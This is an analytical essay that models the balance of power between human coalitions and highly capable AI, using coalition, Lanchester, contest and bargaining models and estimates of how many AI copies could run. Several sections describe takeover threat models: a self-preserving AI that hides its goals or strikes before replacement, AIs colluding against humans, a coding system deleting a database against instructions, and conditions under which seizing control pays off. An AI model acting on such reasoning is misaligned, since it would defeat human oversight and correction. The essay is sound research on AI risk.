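# Estimating the power asymmetry between human coalitions and highly capable AI

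## The question and the quantities it requires

Power asymmetry is the difference between what two sides can each achieve against the other's resistance. It still favours humans over present AI systems, because humans run the computers and can switch them off. People who study the long-term risks of AI want to know how that might change, and whether humans acting together could check a system far more capable than any one of them. Some expect that they could, because people have long united against individuals who try to rule them. Others expect a sufficiently advanced AI to be so far ahead that no coalition could check it. The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured well.

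### Equality by coalition

The hopeful view owes much to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he asked why nomadic foragers so consistently live as political equals when the other African apes are so hierarchical. He argued that foragers have an inverted hierarchy, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Individuals who would otherwise be subordinates form a large coalition (a set of actors who combine their strength against a target) and dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. On his account, the urge to dominate never goes away, so the rank and file must keep putting down assertive individuals to stay equal.

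*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists several ways a group can restrain a dominant leader. People can criticize him, ridicule his boasts and disobey his orders. If he persists, they can desert him, throw him out or kill him.

All this works because of three facts about a foraging band. First, its members have rough parity, meaning that no one is nearly as strong as the others combined. The best fighter may beat any other man, but he can't beat four of them. Second, every member is mortal and within reach of the others, and even the best fighter is vulnerable when he sleeps. Third, the members need one another. Being deserted hurts a bully only if he lives worse alone, as a hunter who shares meat and defence with his neighbours surely does. The band also needs him, which may be why it would try ridicule before violence.

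Researchers disagree about how much depended on the spear. According to *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* (2014), clubs and sharp sticks let even low-ranking males severely wound the strongest, especially by surprise, so people of unequal strength could deter one another. The primatologist Richard Wrangham doubts that weapons started the change. He points out in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021) that spears were already sophisticated 400,000 years ago, but the first signs of a tamer, more group-minded human appear roughly 100,000 years later, with no clear improvement in weapons at that time. He also notes in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019) that coalitions of lions, wolves and chimpanzees can kill adults of their own species without weapons and at very little risk to themselves. If Wrangham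 is right, an even match between individuals matters less than the group's ability to kill any individual at little risk. His account is more useful for thinking about AI, since nobody supposes that one person and one advanced AI would be evenly matched.

The equality of foraging societies did not last everywhere. Boehm estimates that humans were basically egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago, and that by about five thousand years ago more and more of them lived in chiefdoms, some of which grew into despotic states. To explain this change, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) speculate in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, a paper that mainly models how alliances form, that technology and culture may have made coalition size less important than direct control of weapons, information and food. People worry that AI could concentrate control over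 such things.

### The argument about AI and the objection to it

Applied to AI, the argument starts from the premise that a coalition can restrain any member that is not stronger than all the others together. An advanced AI will act in a world of governments, companies, ordinary people and other AI systems, most of which stand to lose if it takes control. They can therefore combine against it, and an AI able to foresee this does better by cooperating than by trying to take control.

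The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed a version in which AI systems do much of the restraining. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he imagined many AIs with different aims joining together, with human help, against any one of them that sought too much power. He called the group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence, and thought it might be the best defence against a single selfish AI. He also objected that earlier writing on AI risk often treated the top laboratory's system as the only one that counts, which leaves out the rivals a power-seeking AI would have if there were many AIs.

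Yet Hendrycks acknowledged that much of Boehm's setting might be missing. A Leviathan is useless if one agent is more powerful than the rest combined, and in many distributions of power or wealth a very few hold a great deal (his example is eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of the world). AIs may have so few weak points that nobody finds an equivalent of the spear. Humans may have little to offer them. AIs that have learned to cooperate might also collude against humans instead of restraining one another. Hendrycks considered building AIs that depend on human wellbeing to function, but he expected them to eventually evolve a way around this dependence.

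In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the same difficulty in terms of bargaining. They accept that humans and an AI might strike a deal that benefits both, but argue that deals between human groups tend to work when both sides gain and neither can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep a stable peace while each believes that attacking would bring about its own destruction, but that reason for peace disappears if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Mutual need can also protect the weaker party, since a predator that needs its prey has reason not to hunt it to extinction. For AI, however, they prefer the comparison with an invasive species, because developers design AI systems to do what people have traditionally done, and so to occupy the same niche. They add that an AI, unlike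 a lone human, can copy itself as often as the available computers allow.

The argument concerns what happens if AI gets far enough ahead, and it leaves open how soon that would be. Bengio and colleagues allow for a period in which AIs still depend on human labour because robotics lags behind, and they suspect that dangerous abilities may rise steadily, with no definite moment of arrival. Someone who thinks that period will be long, or that several rival AIs will advance side by side, can accept everything they say about the balance of power and still expect the balance to hold for a good while.

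### Four quantities

"Balance of power" is too vague to estimate. The facts that let a band restrain a bully, along with the band's ability to act together, suggest four separate quantities to estimate for both the humans and the AI.

- Fighting strength is the ability to win an open contest of force. For AI the contest includes cyber attack and the direction of machines or people, so a system without a body can have some.
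- Economic leverage is the loss one side can cause the other by withholding what it supplies. Humans supply AI systems with chips, electricity and repairs, and AI systems supply humans with a growing amount of work.
- Killability is how easily an attacker can destroy a side or disable it permanently, and what the attempt costs the attacker. The word does not imply that software is alive. Deleting every working copy would count.
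- Coordination capacity is how much of its total strength a side can bring to bear on one aim in time. Humanity's total strength is enormous, and on an ordinary afternoon hardly any of it points in the same direction.

Suppose a restaurant's ten waiters and its only cook disagree over how to divide the tips. The waiters would easily win a brawl, but the cook can close the restaurant by going home on a Saturday night, whereas one waiter's absence would only slow service at a few tables. The cook is also easier to put out of action, since a broken wrist would be enough, while an illness would have to strike most of the waiters to stop table service. However, the cook can act alone, while the waiters have to agree on a plan, and three of them are inclined to take the cook's side. Who has more power therefore depends on the form the conflict takes. It can also change over time. If the owner started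 buying ready-made meals, the cook would lose the power to close the restaurant within a week, but the waiters would be no more likely to win a brawl than before.

John Wentworth's forum post *Three Notions of "Power"* distinguishes dominance, bargaining power, and the ability to get a particular result. His example of dominance is the Chinese emperor Zhu Di, who received shows of submission from foreign envoys and often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram and sold it for a billion dollars when it had 13 employees, had bargaining power but very few people to command. The English farmer Benjamin Jesty got a particular result in 1774, when he protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, while the king of France died of smallpox that same year.

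A commenter on the post replied that dominance rests on credible threats, and that each kind of power can be converted into the other, since a gun can extract money and money can buy a gun. The distinction still holds, but conversion makes estimation harder because a side that is weak on one quantity may be able to make up for it with another. For example, an AI with money but no robots can pay people to do physical tasks.

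### Capability and power

An AI system's capability is what it can do when it tries, while its power is what it can bring about in a particular situation, given the access it has and the resistance it meets. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with locked-in syndrome, which leaves a patient conscious but paralysed. They write that the patient cannot act on the world, however intelligent they are.

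In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that effective power depends on cognitive ability but also on autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with others, and the institutions and controls around the system. A model's power can therefore grow while the model itself stays the same. If it runs on an isolated machine where one researcher reads its answers, its only power is its influence over that researcher. With an email account, a budget and permission to run code, it can carry out plans that it could previously only describe. If a hospital group then relies on it for several years to schedule staff and operating theatres, the managers may keep every right to switch it off but have no acceptable way of running the hospitals the next morning. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this predicament for essential services in general.

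A system's access can be hard to determine because it may have technical access beyond its formal authority, or it may influence the person who holds that authority. Even a system restricted to the internet could have considerable power. Bengio and colleagues point to what human hackers accomplish, and to the fact that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Capability also affects power, because a capable enough system might obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

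A benchmark score measures at most one ingredient of power. The asymmetry can also change without a new model, when operators widen a system's role or when its users forget how to manage without it. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to state which deployment and what time it covers.

### What depends on the answer

Whether an AI has reason to cooperate with humans depends on the power asymmetry between them. Bengio and colleagues consider an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself. While it lacks the means to disempower humans, a mutually beneficial deal is possible, but they expect the deal to last only until the AI acquires those means. Until then, its best course may be to hide its goal. Hendrycks cites a human precedent from Boehm, who noted that predatory people mostly restrain themselves where they expect punishment but still pass their tendencies on to their children. Good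 behaviour from the weaker party is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it became the stronger one.

An AI whose goals matched human interests would cooperate however powerful it was, so the estimate of relative power matters to the extent that the AI's goals are in doubt. But a weak AI may not hold back. Bengio and colleagues point out that a self-preserving AI that knows a new version will replace it might act against humans at once, even without being sure of success, because it gains nothing by waiting.

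The other thing at stake is how long humans can keep correcting their mistakes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compares two definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report is stricter, because the system must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. When a coding system wiped an entire production database against explicit instructions, it arguably met the European definition, but it fell far short of the stricter one because regaining control was simple.

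So far, people have usually been able to check AI systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), evidence of control-undermining capabilities is growing, but the capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control in the stricter sense. A badly designed system can still do damage, but its makers can learn from it and retrain or withdraw the system. Above some threshold of relative strength, no human coalition could check the system or correct the errors remaining in its goals. A government deciding how much of its power grid or army to hand over to AI would want to know beforehand how far away that threshold is.

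## How conflict models turn strength into a threshold

Estimating how far away the threshold is requires a rule for predicting the outcome of a conflict from the strengths of the two sides. Biologists wrote such rules for monkeys, an engineer wrote some for armies, economists wrote one for contests in general, and two papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. The rules' estimates of how large a coalition has to be can differ by a factor of a hundred. Each rule also requires at least one input that nobody knows how to measure for AI.

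### Coalitions of monkeys and men

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, asked when low-ranking male monkeys would gang up on a high-ranking one. In their model, a male's payoff is his share of the group's fertilizations, and each male gets a fixed proportion β less than the male ranked just above him (30% less at β = 0.3). When β is near 0, all males do about equally well, and when it is 1, the top male gets everything. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' payoffs, because Pandit and van Schaik expect motivation to matter more than physical strength.

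The threshold comes from adding up the shares. If the top male gets 1 unit, the males below him get (1 − β), (1 − β)² and so on, which in a large group add up to (1 − β)/β. That sum is greater than 1 only if β is below one half. At β = 0.4, the others together are 1.5 times as strong as the top male and can beat him. At β = 0.6, they are two thirds as strong, whether there are ten or fifty of them makes almost no difference. If strengths add up in this way for AI too, each new member helps a coalition only as much as the strength it brings, and no coalition can beat an AI that has more than half of all the strength.

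A coalition that could win may still not form. *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004) therefore sets two conditions. The coalition must be feasible, meaning that its members' combined strength, minus what they lose by organising and fighting, exceeds the target's strength. It must also be profitable, meaning that each member gains at least as much from winning as it loses by taking part.

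Suppose that five countries, each with a strength of 30 units, face an AI with a strength of 105, and that taking part uses up 5 units of each country's strength. Together they have 150 − 25 = 125, which is enough to win. But if one of them expects to gain only 3 units from victory, it stays out, and the other four have 120 − 20 = 100, which is too little. The example understates the coalition's difficulty, because a country that stays out also benefits if the others win, which gives it another reason not to join.

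Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017), in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, applied both conditions to wars between villages and chiefdoms. In the model, men are more likely to fight when they expect to gain more, and only those who fight count towards their side's strength. Other things being equal, groups that share more equally tend to defeat more despotic ones, even when the despotic group is nominally stronger. A low-ranking man under a despot has little to defend and may do better if the enemy wins and imposes its own division of the spoils. Counting everything humans own would therefore overstate a human coalition's strength if many people had little stake in the existing order.

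Adding strengths together also leaves out the work of coordinating. Pandit and van Schaik tried a penalty that grows with the number of pairs in the coalition (6 pairs for four members, 190 for twenty). Without it, their model most often produces coalitions of six in a group of eleven, while wild baboon coalitions average barely more than two members. The penalty made the predicted coalitions smaller but filled them with the lowest-ranking males, which is not what field researchers saw. Pandit and van Schaik therefore doubt that coordination is the main obstacle for baboons. The larger coalitions of human foragers fit the version without the penalty, perhaps because language makes planning easy. Pandit and van Schaik suggest that this may explain forager equality without invoking the weapons and moral communities that Boehm stressed.

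These models of levelling coalitions start from the weak combining against the strong, which is often the rarer pattern among male primates. The largest field count that Ihara (2024) collected in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* covers 1,188 coalitions of bonnet macaques. Males combined against a target ranked below them all in 594 of these coalitions, and against a target ranked above them all in only 159.

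Ihara's own model shows why a weak party might side with the strongest. Suppose three individuals have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and the weakest must choose whom to help in a fight between the other two. If a pair's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, the weakest wins 70% of the time by helping the strongest and 50% by helping the other. When each winner gets the full benefit, as in a fight over status, the weakest should help the strongest. When the winners divide a fixed prize according to strength, the weakest gets two sevenths of it if it helped the strongest and two fifths if it helped the other. Ignoring the cost of losing, the expected gain is then the same either way, and any extra advantage from fighting as a pair makes the weaker partner the better choice. Whether a small country would join a coalition against an AI might likewise depend on how each side would divide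 the winnings.

The target's strength is the hardest input to obtain for AI. Van Schaik and colleagues say that fighting ability is very hard to estimate even where experiments are possible. They use payoffs as a proxy because they can measure them with paternity tests, and because payoffs follow rank, which reflects fighting ability. Humans and AI systems have no such settled ranking, so an AI's revenue or stock of computers is weak evidence of what it could win by force.

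### Lanchester's laws

How much an extra fighter adds can depend on the kind of fight. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the engineer Lanchester (1916) made the mathematical case for concentrating forces with what he called the N-square law. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) derives both this law and his linear law, which covers fights where forces cannot be concentrated.

Suppose that B blue fighters meet R red ones. Each blue fighter puts opponents out of action at a rate b, and each red fighter does so at a rate r. If they fight in duels along a narrow front, only some number l on each side can fight at any moment, and the losses are:

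dB/dt = −r·l  and  dR/dt = −b·l

Dividing one equation by the other cancels l and leaves dB/dR = r/b, so blue loses r fighters for every b that red loses, however many are waiting behind the front. Blue therefore wins if bB is greater than rR at the start. This is the linear law, under which a side's strength is its members' ability times their number.

Now suppose that everyone can fight at once. All the red fighters cause blue losses, and all the blue fighters cause red losses:

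dB/dt = −r·R  and  dR/dt = −b·B

Dividing again gives bB·dB = rR·dR. Integrating this shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the fight, so blue wins if bB² is greater than rR² at the start, a result known as the square law. Each side's numbers are squared because a larger side does more damage and each of its members also faces a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

Let one actor be q times as strong as each of its opponents, so that R = 1, r = q and b = 1. The coalition needs more than q members under the linear law and more than √q under the square law. For q = 10,000, these thresholds are 10,000 and 100 members.

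q is how fast the actor disables opponents multiplied by how much damage it can take, both relative to a single opponent. An AI that disables opponents a hundred times as fast as any of them could, and takes a hundred times as much effort to disable, has q = 100 × 100 = 10,000. The square law also treats the lone actor as an army that weakens gradually. If it instead fights at full strength until it fails, the coalition needs √(2q) members, or about 141. That correction is small compared with the gap between the two laws.

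People may also not want to join a coalition that is only just large enough to win. Under the square law, 101 opponents would beat the actor with q = 10,000 but lose about 87 of their number. A coalition of 200 would lose about 27, and one of 1,000 would lose only about 5. So a coalition might be able to win with 101 members but be worthwhile for each member only once it has several hundred.

The members also have to fight at the same time. If 150 opponents attacked together, they would win, because 150² is 22,500. If they came in three separate groups of fifty, the AI would beat each group in turn, because 3 × 50² is only 7,500.

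#### Which law applies

The linear law suits fights in which the larger side can't use its numbers. Johnson and MacKay's example is the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse led a thousand Sioux warriors against about thirty men behind a ring of wagons. The decisive attack came up a narrow ravine, where the warriors in front blocked the arrows of those behind, and the defenders held out. A year earlier, two thousand Sioux had surrounded 81 cavalrymen in the open and killed them all. An AI that people could reach only through one well-guarded network connection would be in a similar position to the men behind the wagons. If it depended on dozens of exposed sites, its opponents would have a better chance of striking together.

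The square law has some support from small fights among animals. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) put five ants of a species that is strong in duels into a dish with a larger number of a weaker species that gangs up. An average of 3.4 of the weaker ants were alive after five hours when they started with 13, compared with 12.6 when they started with 15. They ran only five trials at each size, but we would expect such a sharp change near a threshold when fighters can gang up. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* used a square-law model to predict how willing wild chimpanzees were to approach the recorded calls of strangers. The model implied that they should fight only when they outnumber the other side by 1.5 to 1. This is evidence about when chimpanzees choose to fight, which may differ from when they would win.

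Large human battles fit the square law badly. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for it scant at that level, because an outnumbered commander can usually find ground or tactics that reduce the larger side's advantage. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Rubio-Campillo, 2016) compared four versions of the equations with the casualties of more than a thousand land battles fought between 1620 and 1905. In the version that fit best, each side's losses depend on its own numbers, and both armies tire as the battle goes on. The enemy's numbers do not appear in that equation, so extra soldiers would not speed up the enemy's losses. Even in air combat, which was Lanchester's own subject, Horwood, MacKay and Price found that the square law does not hold and that attack and defence follow different rules. For a coalition against an AI, √q is therefore better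 read as an optimistic lower bound than as a forecast.

*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reports that larger animal groups usually win conflicts, but that larger groups of vervet monkeys spread out more and that dispersed groups win less often. In its mathematical model, this effect can entirely cancel the advantage of numbers.

#### When the individual can be copied

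Lanchester's calculation for a lone actor doesn't account for an AI's ability to copy itself. If n copies are each as strong as the original, the coalition needs more than n × q members under the linear law and more than n × √q under the square law. With fifty copies and q = 10,000, it needs more than 500,000 members under the linear law and more than 5,000 under the square law.

Running copies takes computing power, however. If the AI has to divide the same computers among fifty copies, each might work at a fiftieth of the speed. The AI would then gain nothing by copying itself under the linear law. Under the square law, it would still gain if its opponents had to disable each copy separately, and the coalition would need about 700 members instead of 100.

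Replacement matters more than the starting number. In *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts*, an armed group without enemies grows in proportion to its size while it is small. Adding such growth at a rate g to the red side of the square law gives:

dR/dt = g·R − b·B

The coalition makes progress only while it disables copies of the AI faster than the AI can replace them (b·B > g·R). If an AI with 1,000 copies can replace 5% of them an hour, its opponents have to disable more than fifty an hour just to reduce the total. If they can't, more time won't help. Destroying the spare computers would do more good than deleting copies, because it would lower the replacement rate, g. A coalition with trustworthy AI systems of its own could also replace its losses quickly by copying them.

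The hardest input to estimate is q. Military analysts estimate fighting ability from battles, and no coalition has fought an AI. The estimate also depends on what counts as one opponent, since an AI might be ten thousand times as strong as a person but only twice as strong as a large state. Even if we knew q exactly, the coalition's required size would be uncertain by a factor of √q unless we also knew which law applied.

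### The contest success function

Under Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Economists often use a contest success function instead, which turns relative strength into a probability. If A is the AI's strength and H is the human coalition's, the AI's chance of winning is:

p = A^m / (A^m + H^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. The table gives the stronger side's chance for a few values of m.

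| Advantage in strength | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

This function has no fixed threshold because the weaker side always has some chance of winning, so someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable. A coalition that wants a 90% chance of winning must be nine times as strong as the AI if m = 1, but only 1.7 times as strong if m = 4. Greater decisiveness (a higher m) makes a challenge from AI less likely to succeed while humans are ahead, but it would help AI just as much if AI took the lead.

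The strengths in the formula are those each side actually uses. Jones (2021), in *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies*, explains why this matters with a game from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which two players divide their resources between producing wealth and fighting over it. The function sets each player's share of the total product. If one player has 10 units of resources, the other has 5, and m = 1, each player's best response to the other is to spend 3.75 units on fighting. The poorer player fights as hard as the richer one because the richer one has more to lose by taking resources away from production. Both end up with an income of 3.75.

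When three players have 10, 4 and 3 units, the two poorer ones spend nothing on fighting each other because the rich one is a more profitable target. They act rather like a coalition, without an agreement. This supports the expectation that many weaker actors would hold a strong AI in check. But Jones applies the game to Rome and its neighbours, chooses m = 1 partly because it seems realistic for ancient warfare, and suggests that a higher value may suit modern war. Jones also argues that changes in military power have made this pattern less typical of the modern world. An AI also might not face the same choice between production and fighting, since it could switch computers back and forth between the two in a few minutes.

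The hardest input to estimate for AI is m, the decisiveness of the contest. Estimating it requires many contests between sides of known strength, and there have been none between humans and an advanced AI. Even a record of results might not settle it, because a side that wins 94% of the time could have a 2:1 advantage with m = 4 or a 16:1 advantage with m = 1. Decisiveness may also vary with the form of conflict. A cyber attack that locks everyone else out of a network in its first hour is closer to all-or-nothing than a long struggle over factories.

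### Mohseni's bargaining model

Two sides that depend on each other have a reason to make a deal instead of fighting. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when such a deal could leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, and three quantities determine which deals are possible.

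- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that the AI would keep if humans supplied nothing. At θ = 0 it depends on them completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- The cost of conflict for the AI, γ, is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full potential output.
- The share x_h is the part of all resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI.

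Consider an AI that does not care about humans, and measure its output so that all the resources at full productivity would give it 1. If a deal leaves humans a share x, and that is enough to keep them working, the AI gets 1 − x. If there is no deal, it takes all the resources but works at only a fraction θ of its productivity and loses γ in the conflict, which leaves θ − γ. The AI prefers the deal if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, or equivalently if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need x_h to be as well off as before. The AI will therefore leave them more than that only if:

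x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The term 1 − θ is what the AI would lose without human help, and γ is what humans could destroy or disrupt. Together they are all the leverage humans have over an AI that doesn't care about them.

In an example with x_h = 0.2, the AI could keep 90% of its output without humans (θ = 0.9). If humans could reduce its potential output by 5% in a conflict, the right-hand side is 0.15 and the condition fails. At 15%, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the condition holds. The threshold is 10%, so a modest error in estimating γ could reverse the answer.

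The share humans need can change too. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, x_h is 1 divided by the factor by which AI has made resources in human hands more productive, so a fivefold improvement gives a value of 0.2. With a tenfold improvement, x_h would fall to 0.1 and the condition would hold even at γ = 0.05. The formula gives a precise form to the hope that growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support humans.

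Raw capability does not appear in the condition. A more capable AI produces more both with and without human help, so the fraction it would lose stays the same unless θ changes. Capability does affect γ, because γ is measured against the AI's potential output. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, γ is 0.1 when the AI could produce 100 units and 0.01 when it could produce 1,000.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI that can wait longer or commit more firmly may push humans down to the least they will accept. If a conflict would harm them severely, they may accept less than they had before AI, even while the AI still depends on them. The bargaining may also fail.

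Mohseni concludes that humans can't rely on mutual need as AI becomes more capable, and that the AI would eventually have to care about them. This conclusion depends on the stated assumptions that independence rises with capability, that conflict becomes less damaging to the AI and more damaging to humans, and that the AI's bargaining power grows. None of these assumptions follows from the mathematics. If new work for humans kept appearing, for example, θ might never get close to 1.

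The model treats all AI systems as a single party, which someone who expects AI power to remain divided could object to. Mohseni replies that competition among rival AIs would raise the human share only to 1 − θ, since none of them would give up more for human help than it is worth. So division among AIs would help humans only while the AIs still needed them. Humans also lose leverage when they are divided, because groups that supply the same thing undercut one another.

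Another objection is that an AI with no need of humans might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had, provided the AI wants nothing they have. An AI that outbids humans for land and energy could make them worse off without attacking anyone.

γ is probably the hardest of the condition's inputs to estimate for AI. One can begin to study θ by asking how far output would fall if people stopped working. But estimating γ requires predicting how a conflict would go, including what humans could destroy and how quickly the AI could rebuild. γ is also a fraction of what the AI could produce at its full potential, which nobody has observed.

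### When the AI expects humans to switch it off

Mohseni's AI compares a deal with the result of failed bargaining, but an AI might also compare waiting with acting first. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that earns a reward r in each period it runs, with some chance each period that humans will shut it down for good. It can instead seize control at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can switch it off.

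Suppose the AI values a reward one period away at 99% of a reward now, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. If it cooperates, its expected total is r/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50r. If it seizes control at once, it gets 99r − C. It therefore gains by confronting humans if C is less than about 49r. Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by trying to take over, a rational authority that understood this would shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible.

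Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the model leaves out relative strength. One can add it by assuming that an attempt succeeds with probability p and that failure ends in shutdown. If the attempt has no other downside, the AI gains from it only if p is above 50/99, or about 51%. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per period instead of 1%, cooperating is worth about 91r, and p has to be above 92%. In a contest with m = 1, the AI would need to be about as strong as the human coalition to reach the first threshold and more than eleven times as strong to reach the second.

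The strength at which an AI would attack depends partly on how it expects humans to treat it. Lowering the chance of shutdown would give it less reason to attack, but would also make humans less likely to shut down an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

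## Fighting strength: numbers, skill and physical means

An AI deciding whether to attack or wait would need some idea of its chance of winning, and so would the humans trying to deter it. Humans can count their own soldiers, ships and aircraft. Because an AI system has no army, an estimate of its fighting strength has to start from how many copies can run at once, how fast and how well each one works, and which machines and people the copies can direct. The number of copies is the easiest of these to estimate, but published figures still range from about a hundred thousand to nearly two billion, depending on which computers people count and how much computing power they think one copy needs.

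### How many copies could run

The estimate is a division:

number of copies = computing power available / computing power one copy needs

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates how many digital minds could run in 2045 by dividing the total computing capacity available to them by the amount each mind needs. If the systems running digital minds could perform 10²⁴ operations a second and each mind needed 10¹³, they could run 10¹¹ minds, or a hundred billion. But the same computers might instead run a single, very complicated mind. The estimate depends as much on how much computation each mind needs as on the hardware, and nobody knows what a system that doesn't exist yet will need.

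Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of how many copies of a highly capable AI could be run in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that around 2036 someone would build an AI that could do anything a remote worker can. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, and the same computers can run copies once training ends. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he concluded that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

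The figure is so large because training takes far more computation than running one copy for a year. If, in round numbers, training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or 317 million copies for one year. Karnofsky noted that his total is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected it to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

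Newer estimates start from existing hardware and models already in use. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's computers could stand in for on tasks that AI can do. It estimated that OpenAI ran its models on about 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and combined this with data on ChatGPT usage to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The table divides the same hardware by three different estimates of how much is needed to stand in for one worker.

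| What one worker needs | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day, from the speed of human thought | about 80 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, from what GPT-5 used on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, from the human brain | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It separately estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the rest of that computing power could do proportionally as much work, the worldwide total would have been very roughly 45 to 70 million.

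The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes each worker uses 57.6 million tokens a month, or nearly 3 million per working day, which is twelve times the daily figure Epoch AI derived from the speed of human thought. One of its methods also estimates how many AI workers the industry's revenue would pay for, which depends more on customers than on hardware.

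*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same method to AI researchers. One developer can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, which implies 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. If it needed a hundred times more, the central figure would be 200,000.

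The largest recent estimate, for the end of 2027, comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye projected how much high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips factories can make, manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. They then calculated how many chips that would supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable current models. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

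Those totals would require every chip to run agents. If only a fifth of them did, the share Li and Bye assume in their conservative revenue estimate, the range for the best models would fall to between 7 and 34 million. An AI that turned against its developer would also start with, at most, that developer's computers. It would have to capture the rest, rent them, or get the AI systems already running on them to join it.

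Any such count goes out of date quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times, because newer chips suit the work better. Software improvements also raise capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with 2.5 times as much hardware, and concludes that developers could run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model a year later. If capacity grows 4.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the count shifts the estimated date at which AI reaches a given strength by only about eighteen months.

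### Speed and skill

Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computers to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at fifty times human speed. Their total output would equal that of 50 million copies running at human speed.

Speed is easy to count twice. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million comes from tokens per day, so a copy that writes ten times as fast as a worker already counts as ten workers. Li and Bye count running agents and their hours, so speed would be an additional factor there. Fifty slow copies cannot always replace one fast one. They can search fifty networks at once, but if a plan has fifty steps and each depends on the result of the last, only the fast copy can finish it before the defenders have responded to the first step.

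Skill is harder to put into the formula. The worker counts apply only to tasks that models can do, and Epoch AI notes that models can't do many human tasks, however much computing power they use.

One could discount an AI population's size for skill, counting a million half-skilled copies as half a million skilled ones. Lanchester's laws similarly treat skill as a multiplier, which is reasonable for soldiers who are all doing the same job. This approach works badly for research, where one success is enough. If a single copy discovers a flaw in a widely used program, every other copy can use the discovery a minute later, and the group's average skill hardly matters. By contrast, the least reliable copy may matter most in a long operation that one blunder would expose. An AI population could therefore be much better at finding weaknesses than its average skill suggests, and much worse at exploiting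 them over several months without being noticed.

### Cyber attack as a measure of strength

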